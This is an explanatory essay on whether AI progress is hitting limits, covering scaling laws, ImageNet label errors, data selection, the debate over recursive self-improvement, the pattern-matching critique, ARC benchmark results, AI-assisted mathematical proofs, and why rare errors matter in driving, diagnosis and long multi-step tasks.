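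Neither half of the projection came true. The lowest published error rates, apart from one doubtful result, are between 7.6 and 9.0 percent, and nobody spent anything close to $100 billion on ImageNet. CoCa, which reached 9.0 percent in 2022, took about five days to train on 2,048 of Google's chips. At a rental price of roughly $3 per chip per hour, the training would have cost about $750,000.

Wrong labels are a better explanation for why developers stopped than the high cost predicted in the warning. If Volkov and colleagues are right that about 12 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a classifier must repeat at least 58 percent of the wrong labels to score 95 percent, even if it recognises everything else perfectly. The trend behind the forecast had no term for E∞, so the forecast estimated the cost of a score that better recognition alone can't achieve.

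Recognition itself may now take far fewer resources than the forecast implied. The two audits of the remaining mistakes put the best classifiers' error rates at 1.4 and 8.6 percent, on either side of the 5 percent target, so the forecast can't be called simply right or wrong.

### Paying more, and needing less

Under a power law, progress is slow only if the inputs grow slowly, and they have grown exponentially. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the computing used for notable models has increased about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If computing followed the same formula as data, that growth would halve the reducible error every 1.9 years with an exponent of 0.3, and every 5.8 years with an exponent of 0.1. Either rate would look like steady progress on a logarithmic chart.

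One weakness of this reply is that growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies computing by about 150,000 in a decade, and cheaper chips can offset only part of the cost. Stanford HAI also reports that AI companies' revenue is rising historically fast while their computing costs and infrastructure spending reach record levels. The growth can last as long as investors or customers keep paying for it, and scaling laws can't be used to predict how long that will be.

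Developers have also learned to get the same result with less computing. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that the computing needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months has the same effect as multiplying computing by 2.8 each year. Combined with growth of 3.3 times a year, this gives a more than ninefold increase each year, which shortens the halving times in the example from 1.9 years to about one and from 5.8 years to about three.

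The efficiency figures are hard to extrapolate because they describe past discoveries, and finding the next one may take more researchers and experiments. Matching an old result with fewer resources is also easier than reaching a new one, because developers already know it can be done.

A more radical reply is that the power law comes from treating all examples alike. Suppose a machine has to learn the length that separates two species of fish whose lengths never overlap. With randomly chosen fish, the gap between the longest known fish of the shorter species and the shortest known fish of the longer species shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, because most new fish fall outside the gap and don't narrow it. If each new fish instead came from the middle of the remaining gap, it would halve the gap. Twenty fish chosen this way would narrow the gap to about a millionth of its original width,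 which would take about a million random ones.

In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues applied this idea to existing data sets by ranking the training examples by difficulty and discarding some of them. In their mathematical model, keeping the hard examples could make the error fall exponentially with the number kept, if the ranking was good and the share kept shrank as the data set grew. When data were scarce, keeping the easy examples worked better, because a classifier that hasn't learned the basic pattern gains little from borderline cases. When they trained image classifiers on selected data, the error fell faster than the power law predicted over the range they tested.

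The gains on ImageNet were more modest. Most existing ways to rank examples worked poorly on a dataset that large. Sorscher and colleagues developed one that needs no labels, and with it they could discard about a fifth of the training set without losing accuracy. With *b* at 0.3, halving the reducible error takes ten times as much data, so a saving of a fifth is very small by comparison.

Later tests have found both savings and limits. Fadhel Ayed and Soufiane Hayou showed in 2023 that methods that select examples by a score fail when they keep about 30 percent of the data or less, and that random selection usually does better at that level. Beating the power law over a long range depends on keeping such small shares. But Max Marion and colleagues trained language models on 30 percent of a collection of web text, chosen by how predictable another model found it, and got better results than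 with the whole collection. Much of the web is repetitive or garbled, so the gain may come from removing rubbish, which a developer can do only once.

The best selection also depends on how much computing is available. In 2024 Sachin Goyal and colleagues found that good examples lose their value as a model sees them repeatedly. A small training run does best with a strict filter, but a large one repeats the good data so often that it eventually gains more from new examples of lower quality. Selection can therefore save a lot of computing, but it doesn't remove the need for more data.

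### The dispute over scaling in 2026

Many AI companies now hope to offset the rising cost of progress by having AI do the research that improves the next system. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued that this feedback is much too weak for a runaway effect. He expects AI to advance faster than almost any other technology, but he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

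On a scale where 1 is the strength needed for a self-sustaining loop, the present strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, an improvement made by people helps to produce another a fifth as large, which helps to produce one a twenty-fifth as large as the original, and so on until the feedback dies out. The total is 1.25 times the original improvement. Above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

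Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by contrast, argues from evidence on past software progress that if AI takes over AI research entirely, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Forethought describes a future system that can run the whole research cycle, while Naam's figure rests on current data. But Naam thinks that, on present evidence, even fully autonomous research would not be enough to overcome diminishing returns.

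The main weakness of any estimate of this kind is that it fits a curve to a few years in which everything grew at once. For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, while computing has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. If computing produced the whole gain, the next 14 points require 3.3 times as much computing. If better software produced half of it, gaining 14 points from computing alone requires about 11 times as much. Both accounts fit the same two trends, but they imply very different returns to computing. Estimates of software progress also often assume a constant rate, which makes an acceleration hard to see.

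Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the unit of measurement. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, each gain of 14 points on Epoch AI's scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 19. Exponentially growing inputs produce steady progress in points, which looks like diminishing returns, but exponential growth in the odds or in the length of the tasks that models can complete. The curve does not show which of these measures corresponds to economic value or to research ability.

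Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but newer evidence counts against that. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with development, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace is compatible with Naam's main claim, because a loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. Naam also admits the possibility of error and asks for better data.

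The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that reviews the field every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the 12 main conclusions of its third report, by a panel of experts. One is that the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years came from using ever more data and computing, but that this approach is running into limits on both. As a result, the frontier is shifting towards reasoning, in which a model uses more computing on each question after training.

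Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that scaling is constrained by a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing for the largest models. The study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The shortage of data is the more fundamental problem. A scaling law gives the error for any number of examples *n*, whether or not that many examples exist. With an exponent of 0.1, a developer who has already used most of the good text on the internet would need about a thousand times as much to halve the reducible error.

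Giving a model more time to reason avoids the shortage of text, but each further gain still takes more computing. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose smoothly with the computing used per question. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the computing by the same factor.

The panel's conclusion is milder than the headline about running out of road. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. When one input is constrained, the others can still drive rapid progress, as the efficiency figures show. The forecast of limits also calls for caution because it comes from insiders in the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the panel's chair,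 Michael Wooldridge, notes that insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the network design behind most language models.

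## The argument that pattern matching runs out

The commenter of early 2020 didn't blame bad labels or the price of computing. On that account, a system that maps signals to results hits a limit because of what it is. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. A deep-learning system learns statistical regularities from its training examples.
2. Hard tasks need something that regularities don't supply, such as a model of cause and effect, abstract concepts or common sense.
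3. More data supplies only more regularities.
4. So progress on hard tasks must stop, however much data and computing developers add.

A power law with a small exponent makes each gain expensive. If this argument is sound, there is no gain to buy.

### Marcus and Chollet

The best-known defenders of the idea, Gary Marcus and François Chollet, made more careful claims than the one in line 4. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) described the method as a statistical technique for classifying patterns that interpolates well between examples it has seen but generalises poorly beyond them. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. A person who hears that definition once can say whether any friend has a schmister, while a network of the time needed thousands of examples to learn a new category. The paper lists ten weaknesses. One of them, as summarised in *The 30-Year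 Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), is that deep learning can't inherently distinguish causation from correlation.

Marcus's best numerical evidence came from an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They tested sixteen programs that answered questions about paragraphs. When they added one irrelevant sentence to each paragraph, such as an invented claim about a different football final, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent.

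Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing "there might be little need for any other technique". Since data are finite, he concluded that deep learning had to be supplemented. In his *Nautilus* essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he proposed adding symbols, which are codes that stand for things, and operations that work on them whatever they stand for. For example, the rule *x* = *y* + 2 holds for every *y*, including values that nobody has tried. Marcus also objected that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words rather than how well it comprehends them, and that these laws might stop holding.

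Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he called intelligence a process and skill the output of that process.

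On Chollet's view, a system's scores on familiar tasks could rise indefinitely without any increase in its intelligence. A plateau on ImageNet, or the lack of one, therefore wouldn't show whether machine intelligence had stopped improving. Finding that out would require testing systems on tasks that their builders couldn't prepare for.

### Stars, moons and shortcuts

The most direct evidence that networks learn the wrong regularities comes from work on shortcuts, rules that succeed on training data and similar test data but fail elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) demonstrated one with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, training a small network to tell stars from moons using 4,000 pictures. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right.

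The network got all the training pictures right. The researchers then made 2,000 new pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The network had learned to classify the shapes by their position and ignored their appearance. Half of the new stars were in the corners where stars had been in training, so a rule based on position would be right half the time. An ordinary test set, with the shapes arranged as in the training set, would not have exposed the problem.

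More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, which is a small example of the third premise. But Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and then averages the results, so position has little effect. It scored 100 percent on both sets. The same pictures led one network to the shortcut and the other to the intended rule, so the failure can't be due to learning from examples in general. Including some stars in the other corners of the training pictures would also have made the shortcut useless.

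### Altered and longer puzzles

By 2024, language models scored above 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that the models were matching the problems to familiar ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o lost less than a percentage point.

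Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks reduced accuracy by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by about 65 points for the most affected model.

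Desi Ivanova and colleagues published a statistical critique in 2025. Each version of the test had only 100 questions, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time should score anywhere from about 84 to 96 by luck alone. Much of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported was of that size. The new numbers could also make the arithmetic harder. This is a strong objection to the results on changed names and numbers, but luck can't explain drops of 17.5 or 65 points.

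In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another Apple team, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, instead tested models on four puzzles and increased their size step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

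On the smallest puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary models. They did much better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Even giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models still scored zero on them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, instead of the moves themselves, models could handle 15 discs.

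The space limit explains only part of the collapse. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a solution for ten discs needs roughly 10,000, well within the 64,000 allowed, and the models were already failing there. Small slips may explain more. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
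| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A system that follows the rule almost perfectly would still seem to fail suddenly as the puzzles got longer. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments later in 2025, models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the test included only solvable puzzles. The original results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of steps, but weak evidence that they had not learned the rule.

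### Common sense as a test

In 2012, three doubters, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, proposed a test using pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, which they named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The two sentences are nearly identical, so word statistics were supposed to be of little use, and a program would need to know how objects fit inside each other.

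The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58 percent, and the prize required 90 percent. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues got a language model past 90 percent on the standard set by training it on about 40,000 similar problems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Marcus, Davis, Morgenstern and others, accepts that machines had beaten the test but denies that they had common sense.

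They may have been right, since training on 40,000 practice problems is what Chollet meant by "buying" skill. But if critics can always fault a test after a machine passes it, no result could refute their theory. Chollet's tests are more informative because each puzzle follows a new rule, so practice on old puzzles helps less.

### Three versions of ARC

Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with his 2019 paper. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn anything a person can. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and has twice released a harder version.

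| Version | Task | Early scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a grid puzzle | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | 24% for the best contest entry of 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play a game without instructions | 0.51% at launch in March 2026 | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with retained reasoning |

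For five years ARC-AGI-1 was the best evidence for the pattern-matching argument. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o but gained only five points on it. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Scores have since come close to the maximum, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries between June and November 2026 with the same score of 98.5 percent.

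ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI systems for little more than a year. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that a start-up, Poetiq, scored 75 percent on the public puzzles in December 2025, against a human average of 60 percent. Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, caught up a year later. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the hidden puzzles, and that three other teams also passed the 85 percent needed for the Grand Prize.

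ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games and gives no rules or goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines success by the number of actions, so a system that wins only after many wasted actions scores badly. A perfect score means finishing every level in no more actions than the typical person who completed it on a first try. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the best verified score from 7.8 percent to 30.2 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

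Part of that jump came from the set-up. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled OpenAI's staff by scoring low despite having proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to two settings that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history when it ran out of room. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Chollet accepted the change. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he calls general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out software built around the benchmark.

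Scores still depend heavily on the set-up. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with retained reasoning and 70.3 percent without it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2 percent. But even these lower scores are far above any from the spring. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written in March, cites the "persistent difficulty" of ARC puzzles as just what its theory predicts, but that difficulty lasted only about six more months.

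ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model condensed each game into a shorthand of objects, positions and rules, then used it to plan several moves ahead. With retained reasoning, the model needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as AGI, because the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. The next version of its test, due in early 2027, will check whether systems can come up with new ideas. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related doubt that the ARC tests may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle. Counting actions also leaves out prior experience, which Chollet's 2019 definition includes. A person comes to a new game with experience from childhood, while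 Astra comes with training on a vast amount of text and an undisclosed amount of practice on other tasks. Astra may therefore learn a game in fewer moves than a person and still be the less efficient learner by Chollet's definition.

### What changed in the method

The models that broke through on ARC differ from GPT-3 mainly in that they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and have learned to do so partly by trial and error.

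Writing out steps matters because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. It can't solve a problem in one go if the problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers. If the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can keep calculating for as long as it has room. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this greatly enlarges the set of problems the standard design can solve in principle.

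The trial and error is a form of reinforcement learning, which proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation, a piece of code or a formal proof.
2. The checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. Training adjusts the model to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.
4. The cycle repeats with new problems and the adjusted model.

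The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clean example in January 2025. It took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by rewarding correct final answers and use of a required layout, with no worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

A fixed set of labelled examples contains a fixed amount of information, and a model that has absorbed all of it can't learn more by training on the same examples again. A checker keeps producing information because it can judge answers that nobody has written down. Each verdict provides at most one bit, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict provides about 0.01 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the verdicts give it nothing to learn from. Developers therefore need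 problems that are hard for the current model but that it sometimes solves.

Yang Yue and colleagues questioned in 2025 whether this training teaches anything new. They gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. By that measure, the original models often matched or beat the trained ones. A model that is right 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts, so training that raises its success rate from 1 to 60 percent may only bring out an ability it already had. This is a serious point about the models they tested, but it has less bearing on the conclusion in line 4 of the argument, because a person who needs one right answer benefits either way, and repeated rounds of training can build on abilities that were once rare.

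The best ARC systems also use programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which several copies of a language model write candidate programs to transform the grids, run them, and revise the answers. It scored 87.2 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. They reached about 99 percent on the public games in July without changing the models. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, which inflates the figure, but GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13 percent on the public games without their software.

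Long reasoning isn't always necessary. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none", in the set-up that preserves earlier work.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a model that still got multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records, and wrote in the subtitle that no amount of data would bring true understanding of multiplication. Three years later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002.

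The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that, unless P = NP, which few experts believe, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Its truth means known methods of finding approximate solutions to many practical problems are already as good as efficient methods can get. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

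This is very different from choosing among 1,000 labels, because no training set contained the answer and the number of possible proofs is unlimited. The result is hard to describe as interpolation between known examples unless that term also covers most of what mathematicians do.

Marcus objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the procedure or the failure rate (*Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, 2026). He wrote that the system might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. When Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, 2026). He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months, to Lean and to its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and doubted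 that the approach would work in fields such as biology or business.

The complaint about the missing failure rate is fair, because a list of successes can't show how reliable a system is. A physics test provides some of the missing evidence. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the human solutions were incorrect. Incorrect labels lower scores on ImageNet in the same way. With only 50 problems, the true success rate could be as low as about 89 percent. The result is still evidence against the idea that the progress depends on Lean, although these calculations also have definite answers.

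### Which premise failed

The claim that failed is that more data supplies only more regularities. It may be true of a fixed set of labelled examples, but developers found a source of training signal other than sets of examples. The claim also understates what regularities can include, since text and code contain procedures for splitting up a problem, testing a guess and correcting a mistake. A model that learns such a procedure can apply it to a case unlike any it has seen, as Astra did with games that were new to it.

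The claim that hard tasks need more than surface statistics has held up better. The successful systems use variables, rules and programs, much as Marcus said they would have to, and he can reasonably cite Lean as evidence for his view. He didn't foresee in 2022 how much of this symbolic machinery a network would write for itself. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he still recommends combining language models with classical AI, and he stands by the older criticisms in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

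*TASTE*, a paper from August 2026, gives some support to his doubt about fields without a checker. In it, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, from the same generation that solved the physics problems. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

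Ninety-two pairs are too few to prove a decline, since random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is harder to explain by chance. It may be due less to a permanent limit than to the difficulty of checking answers. Experts need time to judge a research proposal and often disagree, so reinforcement learning has far fewer reliable judgments to learn from than in mathematics.

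## Rare errors, driving and medical diagnosis

The early 2020 comment also claimed that 90 percent accuracy is fine for advertising but too low for driving or medicine, where a wrong answer does serious harm. This is correct for a classifier that works alone, and 90 percent accuracy is even less adequate than it sounds when the disease is rare.

### What 90 percent accuracy hides

Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease. A test for it has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it gives a positive result for 90 percent of the people who are ill. Its specificity is also 90 percent, meaning that it gives a negative result for 90 percent of the people who are healthy. Among 10,000 people:

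| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Negative result | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

The test classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 90 percent. But only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, or about 8 percent. Healthy people outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, so misdiagnosing even a small share of them produces many false alarms. A program that always answers "healthy" would be 99 percent accurate but would never detect anyone who is ill.

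In general,

share of positive results that are correct = (*s* × *q*) / (*s* × *q* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *t* the specificity and *q* the share of people who have the disease. Raising the sensitivity to 99 percent would barely help, because 9 percent of positive results would then be correct. Raising the specificity to 99 percent instead would bring the share to 48 percent.

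Even the original test could be useful as a first step, because only about one in 900 people with a negative result is ill. A clinic could give a slower and better examination only to the 1,080 people with a positive result. This would avoid almost nine tenths of the examinations but miss ten people who are ill. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and the treatment.

### Leaving the doubtful cases to someone else

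In selective prediction, a classifier labels a case only when its confidence is high enough. The other cases go to a person or a better test.

The two species of fish from the earlier example show how much this can help. Their average lengths are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so a machine that sorts every fish by length can't be more than 90 percent accurate. Most of its mistakes are on fish close to the cut-off. Suppose it sets aside every fish whose length is within a chosen distance of the cut-off:

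| Distance from the cut-off (standard deviations) | Share of fish the machine sorts | Accuracy on those fish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 62% | 98.2% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 99.3% |

The machine and its measurements are the same in every row. With a distance of 1, it sorts 622 of every 1,000 fish and makes about 11 mistakes. If a biologist identifies the other 378 with 95 percent accuracy, that adds 19 mistakes, and the two together are 97 percent accurate.

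The biologist must have information that the machine doesn't. The machine sets aside the fish whose length doesn't settle the question, so a person with only a ruler would do no better. The machine's confidence must also predict its mistakes well. If it set aside 378 fish at random, it would still get a tenth of the rest wrong.

Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv tried selective prediction on ImageNet in 2017. They set a confidence threshold that guaranteed, with 99.9 percent probability, an error rate of at most 2 percent, and the classifier could still answer for almost 60 percent of the photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The guarantee covers only new photographs from the same source as those used to set the threshold. A classifier can be confident and wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data, and cars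 keep encountering such inputs on the road.

### Many rare cases, few examples of each

If there were 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, such as a mattress falling off a van, and each happened once in 10 million miles on average, a car would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 10 million miles, a fleet would still, by chance, not have met about 37 percent of the kinds. Another 10 million miles would reduce that share to about 14 percent. Real events also differ in frequency, so a fleet that has met the fairly rare ones will still not have met some much rarer ones.

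Statisticians call these rare cases the long tail. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that the main obstacle to an accurate classifier is a shortage of examples of rare cases, not wrong labels. If a kind of input appears only once in the training set, the classifier has no pattern to learn and can only memorise the label. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the classifier labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise. If one-off cases make up enough of the data, a classifier has to memorise them to get close to the best possible accuracy.

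*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and one-off cases are statistically indistinguishable during training. A program that memorises useful one-off cases will therefore also learn some of the labellers' mistakes, like the ImageNet classifiers that repeated wrong labels.

The theory has some experimental support. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks and found that removing the most strongly memorised training examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the mathematical results apply to typical datasets.

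*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) shows in a simple mathematical model that a program which has memorised two rare features separately can handle an input that contains both, even if it has never seen them together. If that carries over to driving, a program trained on overturned lorries and on thick fog might cope with an overturned lorry in fog. However, the experiments used simple data, and the result depended on the design of the network.

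Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, described the problem as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine. The second nine brings it to 99 percent and the third to 99.9 percent, and Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". By his account, the software gained two or three nines during his five years at Tesla and still needed more.

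Each nine removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. Two or three nines in five years would mean that errors halved every six to nine months, which is fast progress. But the figure of two or three nines is one engineer's rough recollection, not a measurement. It may even be optimistic to assume that each nine takes equal work, because with the scaling exponent of 0.3 found for images, each nine takes about 2,150 times as much data as the last. To do better, a company has to search for the cases its cars handle badly instead of waiting for them to turn up.

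### Long chains of steps

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps, as with the Tower of Hanoi. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The number of steps that it can complete with probability *s* is therefore

ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 99% chance of success |
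|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 or 7 | None |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the chain of steps the model can be expected to complete without error ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks therefore give a false impression of slowing progress.

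One study tested language models on long chains of very easy steps. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it was given one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan anything or know any facts. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

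If its error rate were constant, a model that fails that soon would be right on at most about 95.5 percent of its turns. It was nearly perfect at the start, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model erred at turn 100. Very large models stayed accurate when the record was long but correct, yet they were just as vulnerable to a record full of errors. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

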